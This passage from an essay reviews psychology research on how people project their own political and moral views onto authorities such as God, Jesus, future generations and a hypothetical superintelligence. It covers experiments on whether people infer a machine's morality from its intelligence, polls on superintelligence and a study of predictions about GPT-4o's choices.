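Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper found a similar reaction in a 1985 study of television news. They showed 144 Stanford students American coverage of the 1982 massacre of civilians in Beirut refugee camps, which raised the question of Israel's responsibility. Pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students each thought the coverage was biased against their side, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. Pro-Arab students classed 42 percent of the references to Israel as favorable and 26 percent as unfavorable, while pro-Israeli students who saw the same coverage classed 16 percent as favorable and 57 percent as unfavorable.

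Vallone, Ross and Lepper suggested that partisans notice different things and apply different standards. Someone convinced that the facts overwhelmingly favor one side will find a report that gives both sides equal weight unfair, even if they describe its contents accurately. At least one group of students must have been wrong about the direction of the bias, but the study can't show that the coverage was perfectly balanced.

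This is compatible with the experiments in which litigants expected a neutral party to lean their way, because the litigants were imagining a judge's opinion, while the students in 1985 were watching actual broadcasts. People can fill in an imagined opinion with their own views, but they find things they reject in a real one. Anna might therefore sincerely expect a neutral machine to agree with her and, once it disagreed, conclude that it had never been neutral. People may judge a chatbot biased for the same reason.

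They may also question its competence. In 2011, Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman published a study in which about 1,500 American adults read about invented scientists with impressive degrees and posts at leading universities. Each scientist gave an opinion on climate change, burying nuclear waste or letting people carry concealed handguns, and the researchers randomly varied that opinion. For example, some participants read that a scientist considered climate change a serious danger, and others read that he thought the evidence was too uncertain to say. Participants were much more likely to call a scientist a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert when he took the position most common among people with their own cultural values, even though his credentials stayed the same.

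Some of this is reasonable. Suppose Anna is 90 percent sure that a wealth tax would raise money, and 80 percent sure from an economist's résumé that he is a real expert. Suppose also that real experts are right about such questions 90 percent of the time, and that everyone else is right half the time. If the economist then says that the tax would raise nothing, the chance of hearing this from a real expert was

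0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18,

compared with 0.5 for anyone else. Her probability that he is an expert should therefore fall to

(0.8 × 0.18) / (0.8 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 59 percent.

But she should also lose confidence in her own view. The chance that he would disagree with her is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18 if she is right, and 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82 if she is wrong. Her confidence in the tax should therefore fall from 90 percent to

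(0.9 × 0.18) / (0.9 × 0.18 + 0.1 × 0.82) ≈ 66 percent.

If she only downgrades the economist, she ignores the evidence that she may be wrong herself. Kahan and his colleagues measured how people judged the expert, so their results don't show whether people also revised their own opinions as much as they should. If people never revised their opinions, no expert could correct them, and neither could a superintelligence, because they would take its political disagreement with them as a sign that it wasn't very intelligent.

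### How a judge differs from a superintelligence

The students in the motorcycle case stood to gain from a high or low award, depending on their role. Most people gain nothing directly from predicting a superintelligence's politics, which might make them less biased than the students. But people hold political commitments for decades, and the students had their roles for only an hour or so. People also can't read the evidence before learning which side they are on, as some of the students did in 1995. Babcock and colleagues make the same point about real accidents, where the people involved know from the start whether they are the victim.

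A human judge is also much easier to predict than a superintelligence. The judge has to answer the litigants' question under laws they can look up, whereas a superintelligence might have no interest in the question. The students could also find out the judge's award at the end of the session, but nobody can yet check a guess about what a superintelligence would conclude.

The law students may have found it easier to separate their predictions from their own sense of fairness because judges make mistakes. Stark and Milyavsky suggest that legal training teaches students that a judge might value a case differently than they do. Someone who imagines a superintelligence that never errs can't easily make this distinction. Their predictions may therefore be less like the law students' guesses about the judge and more like the students' views of what was fair, which barely changed when they listed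 weaknesses.

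## What people think God, Jesus and future generations would believe

Many people have firm opinions about what a mind much wiser than theirs believes. Religious believers ask what God thinks about abortion or war, and people of all kinds guess how later generations, who will know more, will judge today's disputes. Since nobody has encountered a superintelligence, these guesses are probably the closest precedents for Anna's and Ben's predictions about one.

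People's beliefs about God's opinions also bear on a question that the sandwich-board experiment left open, whether people project their views onto minds very unlike their own, meaning that they use their own views to predict what those minds believe. If people project only onto groups they belong to, as the research cited by Krueger and Clement suggests, believers' own opinions should not influence what they think God believes.

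### God and the average American

*Believers' estimates of God's beliefs are more egocentric* (Epley, Converse and colleagues, 2009) reports seven studies, the first four of which were surveys. Commuters at a Boston train station, University of Chicago students and a nationally representative sample of Americans gave their own views on social and ethical issues, then estimated the views of God and various people. These people included Bill Gates, President George W. Bush, the baseball player Barry Bonds and the average American, according to *Study*, a University of Chicago news release about the research. Participants' own views consistently correlated more strongly with the views they attributed to God than with those they attributed to anyone else.

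Dawes's defense of false consensus can't explain this, because a believer and God don't come from the same population.

People may attribute their own views to God partly because they have little other evidence of what God believes. Yong (2009) explains in *Creating God in one's own image* that people can work out Barack Obama's opinions from his party, his speeches and his colleagues, or by asking him. Believers can pray, read scripture or consult a priest, but different denominations reach very different conclusions by these methods. Yet most people also knew little about Bill Gates's politics, and participants' estimates of God's views were still closer to their own views than their estimates of Gates's views were.

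Believers have another reason to attribute their own views to God, and it doesn't apply to Gates. Someone who thinks God is never wrong about morality can't consistently hold that the death penalty is unjust and that God approves of it. Consistency therefore explains some of the correlation between believers' own views and those they attribute to God. But it doesn't determine which view should give way when the two conflict. A believer could attribute her own view to God, or learn God's view from scripture and adopt it.

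The same reasoning applies to a superintelligence only if Anna also assumes that a very intelligent machine would be right about morality, as Christians usually assume God is.

### Changing people's minds and asking about God again

The surveys can't show whether believers project their politics onto God or take their politics from their religion. *The Ultimate Argument from Authority* (2009), a blog post about the research, adds a third possibility, that culture or some other factor shapes both. Epley tried to deal with this problem by asking participants for their own views first and then, in random order, for the views of God and other people. This stopped them from adjusting their own answers to fit what they had just said about God, but it couldn't show where they had got their opinions years earlier.

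In one of two experiments, about 145 people read arguments about affirmative action. Some read a strong argument in favor (that it counters bias in the workplace) and a weak one against (that it raises uncomfortable issues). Others read a strong argument against (that it amounts to reverse discrimination) and a weak one in favor (that the celebrities Britney Spears and Paris Hilton supported it). Those who read the strong argument in favor were more supportive of affirmative action and more likely to think that God supported it too.

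A skeptic could reply that a good argument ought to affect one's estimate of any good reasoner's opinion, including God's. This objection applies less to the other experiment, in which 59 people wrote a speech about the death penalty and delivered it on camera, some arguing for their own position and some against it. Being asked to argue one side is no evidence about what God wants. But people's opinions moved toward the side they had argued, and their estimates of God's opinion moved too, while their estimates of other people's opinions did not.

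These experiments show that changing a believer's own view can change the view she attributes to God, but not that this is why most believers think God agrees with them. To find out how much influence runs the other way, researchers would also have to change what people believe God thinks, for instance with an unfamiliar passage of scripture, and see whether their own politics changed. Yong's conclusion that consulting God is little more than "spiritual sockpuppetry" goes too far. God's presumed views may still guide people who are unsure of their own, according to the University of Chicago's release. Another limitation of the experiments is that nearly all the participants were American Christians.

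In the seventh study, 17 people lay in a brain scanner and considered how they, God and the average American felt about issues such as universal health care and euthanasia. The medial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain that is more active when people think about themselves, was about as active when participants considered God's views as when they considered their own, and less active when they considered the average American's. This fits the other studies but adds little to them, because the sample was very small and the region has other functions. *A review of the neuroscience of religion* lists it among the areas that researchers have linked to understanding the minds of others. We therefore can't tell from its activity whether participants were consulting their own opinions or whether God felt more familiar to them than a statistical average.

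Better evidence that projection goes beyond consistency comes from a study of how people picture God. In *The faces of God in America*, Jackson, Hester and Gray (2018) showed 511 American Christians 300 pairs of blurry faces and asked which face in each pair looked more like God. They averaged the faces chosen by different groups of participants, then asked people who didn't know the hypotheses to compare the results. Older participants had picked an older God, and participants who considered themselves attractive had picked a more attractive one. Consistency doesn't require older people to believe in an older God, so the participants must have been drawing on themselves in some other way. But they didn't always do so. Men and women pictured an equally masculine God, and the difference between Black and white participants' images was small enough to be due to chance.

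Liberals also pictured God as younger, more feminine and more loving than conservatives did, while conservatives pictured God as wealthier and more powerful. Jackson and colleagues attribute this to liberals wanting tolerance from God and conservatives wanting social order. They acknowledge that the method has a weakness, because with enough raters almost any difference between two faces becomes statistically significant. Their case therefore depends on many such differences pointing the way they predicted.

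### Where Christians place Jesus

Liberal and conservative Christians in one study each placed Jesus close to their own politics, even though the Gospels record what he taught. In *How Christians Reconcile Their Personal Political Views*, Ross, Lelkes and Russell (2012) asked American Christians to rate their own politics, and those Jesus would have if he were alive today, from 1 (most extreme liberal) to 100 (most extreme conservative). The 213 liberals put themselves at 20.75 on average and Jesus at 26.98. The 261 conservatives put themselves at 77.09 and Jesus at 72.82.

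If both groups had relied only on a shared understanding of the Gospels, they would have put Jesus in the same place. If they had simply copied their own views, they would have put him 56 points apart. They put him 46 points apart, about four fifths of the way to pure copying. (The paper's text reverses these two gaps, but its table of averages is correct.) On specific issues the pattern was much the same:

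| Issue | Gap between the two groups' own views | Gap between the views they attributed to Jesus | Correlation between own views and Jesus's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics in general | 56.34 | 45.84 | 0.70 |
| Taxing the rich more to help the poor | 44.76 | 42.60 | 0.69 |
| Easing citizenship and services for illegal immigrants | 41.69 | 36.80 | 0.57 |
| Limiting marriage to a man and a woman | 54.43 | 45.37 | 0.75 |

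On taxes, the subject of Anna and Ben's dispute, liberals and conservatives differed almost exactly as much in the views they attributed to Jesus as in their own views.

Still, people saw some differences between Jesus's views and their own. Across the four issues in the survey, the fourth being abortion, the average Protestant placed Jesus about 19 points away from their own position and the average Catholic about 24 points away. Catholics may have found it harder to attribute their own views to Jesus because their church publishes official positions on many of these questions, although the survey didn't test this.

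Conservatives also placed Jesus to their left on taxes and immigration, where the Gospels emphasize concern for the poor and for strangers. Liberals placed him to their right on gay marriage and abortion, which traditional church teaching opposes. On the other two issues, each group thought Jesus would hold a more extreme version of its own views. Liberals thought he would be even more liberal than they were on taxes and immigration, and conservatives thought he would be even more conservative on gay marriage and abortion. Ross and his coauthors had predicted this, reasoning that Christians idealize Jesus and admit that they fall short of his example.

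On every issue, both groups placed Jesus on the same side of themselves: to the left on taxes and immigration, and to the right on marriage and abortion. They seem to have roughly agreed on which way Christian teaching leans but adjusted from different starting points, which is why the gap on taxes hardly narrowed. Predictions about a superintelligence could work the same way. For example, Anna and Ben might both expect it to be less sentimental than they are but still disagree about which side it would take on taxes.

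People can also bring an authority closer to their own politics by choosing which of its teachings matter most. Participants judged whether Jesus's teachings on personal morality or those on fellowship and caring for the less fortunate were more important to being a good Christian. Half of the liberals and two thirds of the conservatives called them equally important. Another 41 percent of liberals chose fellowship and 9 percent chose morality, while 21 percent of conservatives chose morality and 14 percent chose fellowship. A liberal who concedes that Jesus would oppose abortion can add that it wouldn't have been his main concern. Someone who concedes that a superintelligence would disagree with them about an issue could likewise say that the issue wouldn't be its main concern.

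### Does religion shape politics instead?

Ross and colleagues explain their findings by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. A Christian who opposes higher taxes but thinks Jesus would favor them may find it easiest to resolve the conflict by revising her idea of Jesus. But the survey measured everything at one time, so, as they acknowledge, it can't establish which belief came first. Conservative Christians may be conservative partly because of what they believe Jesus taught.

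One of their results fits both explanations. The correlation between people's own politics and those they attributed to Jesus was 0.76 among participants for whom Christianity was very central to their identity, and 0.55 among the others. Devout people should find disagreeing with Jesus more uncomfortable, so they have more reason to revise their idea of him. They should also be more willing to take their politics from him.

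Opinions on taxes give a better clue to which belief came first. The paper describes research suggesting that many Christians sided with the Republicans because of cultural issues such as abortion, then picked up the party's economic positions from the people around them. If so, their opinions on taxes came from the party, and their belief that Jesus would share them probably came later. Ross and colleagues also point out that Christian political movements in the United States were largely progressive before the 1970s. The Gospels haven't changed since then, so their text alone can't explain the later conservatism.

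Neither point shows that individuals project their own views. Liberal and conservative Christians usually attend different churches and hear different sermons, and church leaders can emphasize some teachings and skip others. A conservative who says that Jesus would oppose a wealth tax may be accurately repeating what she has heard in church since childhood. In that case, her community adjusted its account of Jesus's views, perhaps long before she joined.

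For these reasons, the speech experiment is stronger evidence of projection than the survey of Christians, even though it involved far fewer people. In a study of how children and adults attribute moral beliefs, Heiphetz, Lane and colleagues (2018) cite both papers as showing that American adults see God's ideological beliefs as especially similar to their own.

The reverse explanation, that people got their politics from the figure they are asked about, mostly doesn't apply to a superintelligence, because no one has gotten their politics from one. If liberals and conservatives made different predictions about it, they would have to be projecting, repeating what others on their side had told them, or relying on different beliefs about how companies would build it.

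### The belief in a favorable future

Future generations are a less extreme case than God. Nobody considers them infallible, but they will have had more time to find out who was right.

Rogers, Moore and Norton (2017), in *The Belief in a Favorable Future*, report six studies of what people expect future generations to think. In the first, they asked 254 Americans for their views on nine topics and whether each view would become more or less common, usually over the next 20 years. On every topic, most people expected opinion to move toward their own view. The share ranged from 64 percent for being a basketball fan to about 90 percent for views on climate change and on Donald Trump.

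People took some account of trends. Of those who wanted abortion to be easier to get, 91 percent expected more Americans to agree with them in 20 years. Of those who wanted it to be harder to get, 47 percent expected easier access to become the more popular view. As with Jesus, both groups seem to have drawn on common knowledge but leaned toward their own side. Some views do spread, so expecting one's own to spread isn't always a mistake. The evidence of bias is that people with opposite views made such different forecasts about the same country.

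The second study compared these forecasts with ordinary false consensus. About 600 people estimated how many of the study's participants supported Trump at the time and how many would in a year. Supporters estimated 49 percent at the time and 57 percent in a year, while opponents estimated 37 and 29 percent. The gap between the two groups was therefore 12 points for the present and 28 points for the future. About 35 percent of the participants supported him at the time, so the opponents' estimate of current support was nearly correct.

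Rogers and colleagues had expected the larger gap for two reasons. People can't observe future opinions, so they have less evidence to correct their guesses. People also tend to think their current views are true, so they assume that those who disagree will eventually discover this. Both reasons apply more strongly to a superintelligence. Its opinions are at least as hard to observe, and people can imagine that it has already made every discovery their opponents still need to make.

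Participants also had a financial stake in the result. Half would receive a bonus that grew if support for Trump rose, and half would receive one that grew if it fell. All could earn an extra dollar by estimating their bonus accurately. People tended to predict the change that would pay them more, much as the students in the motorcycle case expected a judge to favor their side. Their politics also affected their estimates. Among those who would profit from a rise in support, Trump's supporters expected a larger bonus than his opponents did, and the reverse was true among those who would profit from a fall.

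People outside the United States also hold this belief. In surveys of 824 people in China, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, 62 percent expected most of their fellow citizens to share their political leaning in 20 years. Random guessing among the three options (left, right and middle) would give about 33 percent. The share was highest in Japan, at 73 percent, and lowest in the Netherlands, at 45 percent, where the differences between the left, right and middle groups could have been due to chance.

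Someone who regards a preference as a matter of taste has little reason to expect the world to adopt it. To test this, the researchers asked 277 people whether they preferred Apple's or Android's phone software. Some then wrote a few sentences on why a sensible person might share their preference, and others on why one might prefer the alternative. Those who wrote in support of their own preference rated the choice as more objective, at 50 out of 100 compared with 40 for the other group. Of these supporters, 85 percent expected their favorite to be the more popular one in five years, compared with 70 percent of the others.

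This supports the idea that people expect more agreement when they think a question has a correct answer. But one group had also thought of reasons for its own preference and the other of reasons against it, which could explain the result instead. Litigants' predictions also became less biased when they listed the weaknesses in their own case, and nobody attributed that to a change in how objective they thought the law was. The study was also about phones, and its result may not apply to politics. If it does, the people most confident that a superintelligence will agree with them should be those who see their politics as a matter of fact.

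People can separate what others will believe from what the powerful will do. In another study, 96 percent of people who thought the public would come to share their views on marijuana expected the law to follow, and the figure was the same for same-sex marriage. It was 60 percent for military spending and 54 percent for government surveillance, where participants thought officials paid less attention to public opinion. Anna could likewise expect a machine to conclude that she is right about taxes without expecting it to act on that conclusion.

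### Expecting to win and doing less

The last study tested whether people who expect a favorable future are less willing to help bring it about. In June 2014, the Democratic Governors Association emailed 660,542 addresses to raise money for Charlie Crist, who was running for governor of Florida. Half of the recipients, chosen at random, read that a new poll had the Democrats leading 44 to 40, and the other half read that a poll had them losing 42 to 41. Both polls were real. In a pilot test with an imaginary race, 95 percent of Democrats who read that their candidate was ahead expected a win, and 13 percent of those who read that the candidate was behind did.

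Good news reduced donations. After reading that the Democrats were leading, 145 people gave a total of $2,954.50, compared with 196 people who gave $4,413 after reading that the party was losing. The difference in the number of donors is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in the amount given is less certain (p = 0.077), and it came from people who had donated before.

These are small numbers out of more than 600,000 addresses, and the emails differed in more than the poll. One asked people to protect a lead and the other asked them to turn the race around, and the second appeal may be more persuasive. Recipients also learned about a single election, not that their opponents would come to agree with them. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people do less when they expect to win than it is about why they expect to win. If the same holds for AI, people who expect a superintelligence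 to share their politics may see less need to influence how companies build it.

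## Nine experiments on whether people infer a machine's morality from its intelligence

Someone who expects a superintelligence to share their politics may be assuming that intelligence makes a mind more moral. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) tested whether people think more intelligent machines are more moral. They ran nine online experiments with about 3,900 people in the United Kingdom and preregistered at least eight. Their results bear on two of the four claims that make up the expectation of agreement: that a more intelligent system finds the answers to moral questions, and that finding them changes what it pursues.

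### Tom and OmegaAI

In the five main experiments, participants read about either an invented AI called OmegaAI or an invented man called Tom. In Study 1a, some of the 695 participants read that experts had tested OmegaAI's or Tom's intelligence and found it extremely high, while others read that it was very low. (The rest read about high or low morality instead.) Participants had to assume the experts were right, then rate how moral OmegaAI or Tom was from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). OmegaAI averaged 3.49 when described as highly intelligent and 2.55 when described as having very low intelligence. Tom averaged 4.85 and 4.25, respectively.

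Myers and Everett also had people rate an agent before and after reading about a breakthrough that raised only its intelligence. They did this to isolate the effect of intelligence, since people might otherwise assume that whoever built such a clever AI had also worked on its ethics. OmegaAI improved through an advance in machine learning, while Tom took a pill that raised his intelligence from very low to superhuman. In Study 1b (739 participants), OmegaAI's morality rating rose from 2.43 to 3.54 after the breakthrough, and Tom's rose from 3.99 to 4.22.

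Both designs have weaknesses. People who answer the same question twice, with one change in between, may guess that the researchers expect a different answer the second time. Comparing separate groups avoids this problem, but the instructions in Study 1a asked people what they expected of the agent "given" its high intelligence, which may have prompted them to infer something from its intelligence. Participants also knew almost nothing else about the agent. The experiments therefore show that people treat intelligence as a sign of morality when they have little other information. They might rely on it less if they knew who had built the machine and why.

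The description of the machine's intelligence can also influence the result. In one of four pilot experiments, OmegaAI either identified a promising vaccine within minutes or produced biological nonsense. People judged the successful version to be more moral, but helping to cure diseases suggests kindness as well as intelligence. Myers and Everett then used more general descriptions, and people still inferred morality from intelligence.

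Participants expected a highly intelligent OmegaAI to be more moral than an unintelligent one, but less moral than an average person. On a scale from −3 (much less moral than an average person) to 3 (much more moral), the highly intelligent version averaged −0.76 in Study 1a and −0.54 in Study 1b. If Anna would trust a superintelligence to decide what a fair tax is, she expects far more of it than these participants did.

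Myers and Everett asked people how familiar they were with AI and, in some of the experiments, also gave them a short quiz about it. Neither familiarity nor quiz scores had much connection with how strongly people inferred morality from intelligence, although the quiz was so easy that most participants in one experiment answered every question correctly.

### Knowing what is right and caring about it

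Calling a machine more moral could mean that it has more moral competence, more moral motivation, or both. Moral competence means knowing moral norms, predicting the moral effects of actions and explaining moral judgments. Moral motivation means caring about acting well, such as avoiding harm and being fair.

The last three experiments measured competence and motivation separately, with three questions about each. Myers and Everett also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent was working toward. This is close to the meaning it has in the orthogonality thesis, and it gave participants less reason to treat good intentions as part of intelligence. Study 2a compared separate groups, totaling 353 people, and Study 2b had 362 people rate an agent before and after a breakthrough. The average ratings, again from 1 to 7, were:

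| | Study 2a: low intelligence | Study 2a: high intelligence | Study 2b: before | Study 2b: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmegaAI's moral competence | 2.08 | 4.01 | 2.22 | 4.73 |
| OmegaAI's moral motivation | 2.77 | 4.03 | 2.76 | 4.51 |
| Tom's moral competence | 3.05 | 5.64 | 3.22 | 5.63 |
| Tom's moral motivation | 3.79 | 4.65 | 3.94 | 4.78 |

Higher intelligence raised participants' judgments of the machine's moral competence most, which is reasonable because learning what people consider wrong is partly an intellectual task. But it also raised their judgments of its moral motivation, even though they had just read that intelligence meant only being good at achieving goals.

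In Study 2b, the breakthrough raised perceived motivation more for OmegaAI (d = 1.07) than for Tom (d = 0.56), where d is the average change in rating divided by the standard deviation of the changes. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 86 percent of participants rated OmegaAI's motivation higher after the breakthrough, and about 71 percent rated Tom's higher.

OmegaAI gained more mainly because it started lower, and it still finished slightly below Tom. People may think that a very unintelligent man can be kind but that a very unintelligent machine can't care about anything. Myers and Everett similarly suggest that people see morality as intuitive in humans but as a product of computation in machines. In Study 2a, OmegaAI also gained more from high intelligence than Tom did, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. So the evidence that people expect smarter machines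 to care more is much stronger than the evidence that intelligence makes a bigger difference for machines than for humans.

In Study 3, 365 people said directly how much the breakthrough had changed each trait, using a slider from −50 (drastically reduced) to 50 (drastically increased). On average, they thought it had raised OmegaAI's intelligence by 43 points, its moral competence by 19 and its moral motivation by 14. The figures for Tom were 41, 19 and 12. Participants could have left the motivation slider at zero, so many of them must believe that greater intelligence would make an agent care more about being moral, though they expected only a moderate improvement.

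Participants who expected a larger gain in motivation also expected a larger gain in trustworthiness. But among people who expected the same gain in motivation, those who expected more competence trusted the agent slightly less. That makes sense, because an agent that understands people better without caring more about them can manipulate them more easily. These participants seem to have understood the difference between knowing what is right and caring about it, but still expected greater intelligence to increase both.

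Myers and Everett call this inference a "moral illusion" of intelligence, but they acknowledge that smarter machines could usually behave better even if the orthogonality thesis is true. For instance, developers may train their most capable systems most carefully. Whether intelligence alone would make a machine care about acting morally is a separate question, which people can't answer by intuition.

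### Why a halo effect isn't enough

One possible explanation is the halo effect, in which one good quality improves people's impression of all the others, as when they assume an attractive stranger is honest. On this account, participants liked the sound of OmegaAI and reasoned very little about intelligence and morality.

Myers and Everett argue that a generally favorable impression of the agent would have raised every rating by a similar amount, whereas intelligence affected ratings of competence more than motivation and affected OmegaAI differently from Tom. They add that raising an agent's morality improved its perceived intelligence more than raising its intelligence improved its perceived morality. This last argument is weaker than the others, because in Study 1b the pattern held for Tom (0.55 points against 0.23) but not for OmegaAI (0.99 against 1.11). The pattern was much stronger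 for the AI in one pilot, but participants read that a system barely able to answer basic questions had become astoundingly good at moral problems, which also makes it sound more intelligent.

The danger ratings are better evidence against a simple halo effect. In several experiments, participants thought the smarter AI was more dangerous, but they should have thought it safer if they had just formed a better overall impression of it.

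A halo effect could still explain part of the inference. People may also assume that intelligence and morality are linked in machines because they believe the two are linked in humans, or they may imagine responsible developers who would make sure that a powerful system behaved ethically. Myers and Everett doubt this last explanation because people made the same inference about Tom, who has no developers, and because the breakthrough concerned only intelligence. But people could reach similar conclusions about a man and a machine for different reasons.

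### More trustworthy and more dangerous

The next table gives the average ratings of AI systems for trustworthiness and danger in the first eight experiments, with the figure for lower intelligence first:

| Experiment | Trustworthiness | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot A: experts' forecasts about AI | 3.26 → 3.80 | 4.05 → 5.08 |
| Pilot B: vaccine research | 3.10 → 4.63 | 4.39 → 4.07 |
| Pilot C: breakthrough in a chatbot | 3.82 → 3.64 | 4.06 → 4.89 |
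| Pilot D: breakthrough in an autonomous AI | 2.96 → 3.37 | 3.92 → 4.81 |
| Study 1a: separate groups | 2.70 → 4.29 | 4.38 → 4.39 |
| Study 1b: breakthrough | 2.49 → 4.29 | 4.49 → 4.51 |
| Study 2a: separate groups | 2.51 → 4.48 | 4.60 → 4.49 |
| Study 2b: breakthrough | 2.48 → 4.52 | 4.68 → 4.31 |

Participants trusted the more intelligent AI more in every experiment except Pilot C. But their ratings of its danger rose by almost a point or more in only three experiments, stayed about the same in three, and fell slightly in Pilot B and Study 2b, where the evidence for a real decrease was weak. In Study 3, people expected the breakthrough to make OmegaAI more trustworthy (by 18 points) and more dangerous (by 13).

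People can consistently expect a more intelligent machine to be both more trustworthy and more dangerous. Suppose greater intelligence halves the chance that a machine has harmful aims, from 20 to 10 percent, but lets it do 100 times as much damage if it has them. The machine then deserves more trust, but the expected damage rises fiftyfold, from 0.2 × 1 to 0.1 × 100. Myers and Everett propose a similar explanation, that people think intelligence makes a machine more able but less willing to do harm.

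The results also depend on how researchers ask the question. Studies 2b and 3 described an AI that a breakthrough took from very low to very high intelligence. When people rated its danger before and after the breakthrough, their ratings fell slightly, but when asked directly how the breakthrough had changed its danger, they reported an increase. The AI's starting intelligence may also matter. In Pilots C and D, the AI began at roughly the level of existing chatbots, and the breakthrough made it seem clearly more dangerous. A machine of very low intelligence may already seem dangerous because it is likely to make mistakes.

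In all five experiments that included Tom, he seemed more dangerous when he was more intelligent, although the difference in Study 1a could be due to chance. (Myers and Everett write that intelligence made him seem less dangerous there, but their averages are in the opposite direction.) A much smarter Tom gained little trust, perhaps because people can easily imagine a clever man who is cruel. Myers and Everett cite a 2022 study by Koverola and colleagues in which people associated immorality with superhuman mental abilities gained through neurotechnology. But Tom's pill made him seem slightly more moral, so people's reactions to enhanced humans probably depend on the details of the story.

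### Polls about superintelligence

In December 2023, the polling company YouGov asked 2,082 adults in Great Britain how a superintelligence would treat people. Forty-two percent expected it to treat people poorly, 15 percent expected it to treat them well, and 43 percent gave neither answer. In another YouGov question that month, 37 percent were comfortable with AI of human-level intelligence, but 26 percent with AI more intelligent than the average human.

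These answers are compatible with the ones about OmegaAI, though they sound much gloomier. People can believe that intelligence makes a machine more moral without believing that it makes the machine moral enough. In six of the eight experiments that compared the AI with an average human, people considered even the highly intelligent version less moral than the human. The poll also didn't include a story about OmegaAI, and YouGov suggests that decades of *Terminator* and *Matrix* films may have influenced respondents.

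Many of the 42 percent probably don't expect a superintelligence to agree with them, since few people would expect a machine that shared their values to treat humanity badly. An environmentalist who thinks humans are ruining the planet, however, might expect a superintelligence to agree and to treat people badly for that reason.

No newer poll seems to have repeated this question, but Americans were worried about AI in September 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, though Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. Someone who fears criminals with powerful chatbots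 may have no opinion about the chatbots' values, so these polls are less informative than YouGov's about how people imagine a superintelligence.

Myers and Everett worry that people who think smarter AI is automatically safer will see less need for safety work. Most Americans don't seem complacent so far. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, 64 percent of adults wanted an immediate pause in developing advanced AI until it is proven safe.

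### Moral disagreement with an alien

Whether people expect a machine to agree with them may depend on how human they imagine it to be. In *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), Sarkissian, Park and colleagues asked 223 students at Baruch College in New York about two acts: a man killing his youngest child because he finds the child unattractive, and a man stabbing a random passerby to test a new knife. The students imagined that a classmate considered the act wrong and that someone else considered it permissible, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that at least one of the two must be mistaken.

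Agreement averaged 5.4 when the person who approved was Sam, an ordinary student at the students' college, and 4.4 when the person belonged to an isolated warrior tribe in the Amazon. It averaged only 3.2 when the one who approved was a Pentar, an extraterrestrial with no interest in love or friendship whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. The students who were told about the Pentar leaned toward thinking that both views could be correct, even about killing a child. Sarkissian and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern among 151 students in Singapore.

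The Pentars closely resemble a well-known example in writing about AI, a superintelligence that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. If Anna imagines superintelligence this way, she may think that its moral views and hers could both be correct. She would then have no reason to expect it to adopt her views as it became more intelligent.

Later research casts doubt on this interpretation. Students may have assumed that a Pentar doesn't understand what killing a child involves, in which case it isn't disagreeing with anyone about the same act. When researchers changed the design to address this, participants again often believed that one side had to be wrong. A superintelligence would presumably understand the act, so people might judge its moral views by the same standard as a classmate's, however strange its mind.

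### Whose morality people have in mind

Myers and Everett came closest to measuring whether people expect AI to agree with them. In Pilot A, they asked how far future AI would support "the same kinds of ethical values and behaviours that humans agree are important." Participants who read that AI would surpass human intelligence averaged 3.20 out of 7, compared with 2.57 among those who read that it wouldn't. But the question was about values that humans agree on, and political disputes are mostly about values that people don't share or rank differently.

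The later question about fairness has a similar limitation. It mentions equality, discrimination and impartiality, and far more Democrats than Republicans chose equality in the Gallup poll on American values. Anna and Ben could both expect a smarter OmegaAI to be fairer while imagining that it would favor different tax policies. If people normally judge morality by their own standards, expecting a smarter machine to be more moral means expecting it to move closer to their own views. But participants may have been thinking only of moral rules that almost everyone accepts, such as not hurting people for fun.

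People can also expect a machine to hold moral views they distrust. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, report that people expect these advisers to lean toward utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effects on everyone's well-being, and distrust those that do. Someone might therefore expect a superintelligence to approve of sacrificing one person to save five, and think less of it as a result. These results concern advisers rather than superintelligence, but they suggest that people's ideas about machine morality don't all come from their own values.

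The 2026 experiments are also limited because nearly all the participants were British and were reacting to a few paragraphs about systems that don't exist. Myers and Everett suggest having people watch an AI make decisions instead, to see whether they draw the same conclusions from intelligent behavior as from a description of it.

The missing study of what partisans expect a superintelligence to conclude would be easy to run. Researchers could record participants' views on ten policies, then ask what OmegaAI would conclude about each, describing it to some people as no smarter than an average person and to others as superintelligent. If people expect intelligence to lead to their own politics, liberals' and conservatives' predictions should be further apart for the superintelligent version. Researchers would also need to ask what OmegaAI would do, since people may expect it to know the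 right policy without caring about it. If both sides expected greater intelligence to move OmegaAI in the same direction, for instance toward cold calculation, that would suggest a shared stereotype of machines rather than projection.

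## Predicting a chatbot's choices, and judging whether it is biased

Economists have run a similar study about money instead of politics. In January 2025, He, Shorrer and Xia paid 300 Americans to predict a chatbot's choices (*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, 2026).

Participants first made nine choices of their own to earn tokens. They decided how much to bet, how large a payment they would need to wait longer, how much to give a stranger and how to play two games of strategy. They then learned that a chatbot had faced the same problems thousands of times on behalf of a human user, and guessed its average answer to each. A guess within 10 percent of that average earned 100 tokens, worth ten cents. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, but participants didn't know this.

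| Task | Participants' own choice | Their prediction for the chatbot | GPT-4o's choice | Self-projection (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet from 100 tokens, 35% chance of tripling it | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 | 0.368 |
| Bet from 200 tokens, 50% chance of 2.5 times the bet | 91.8 | 96.8 | 123.1 | 0.442 |
| Tokens in 60 days worth as much as 150 in 30 days | 300.5 | 282.3 | 174.9 | 0.459 |
| Gift from 100 tokens | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 | 0.347 |
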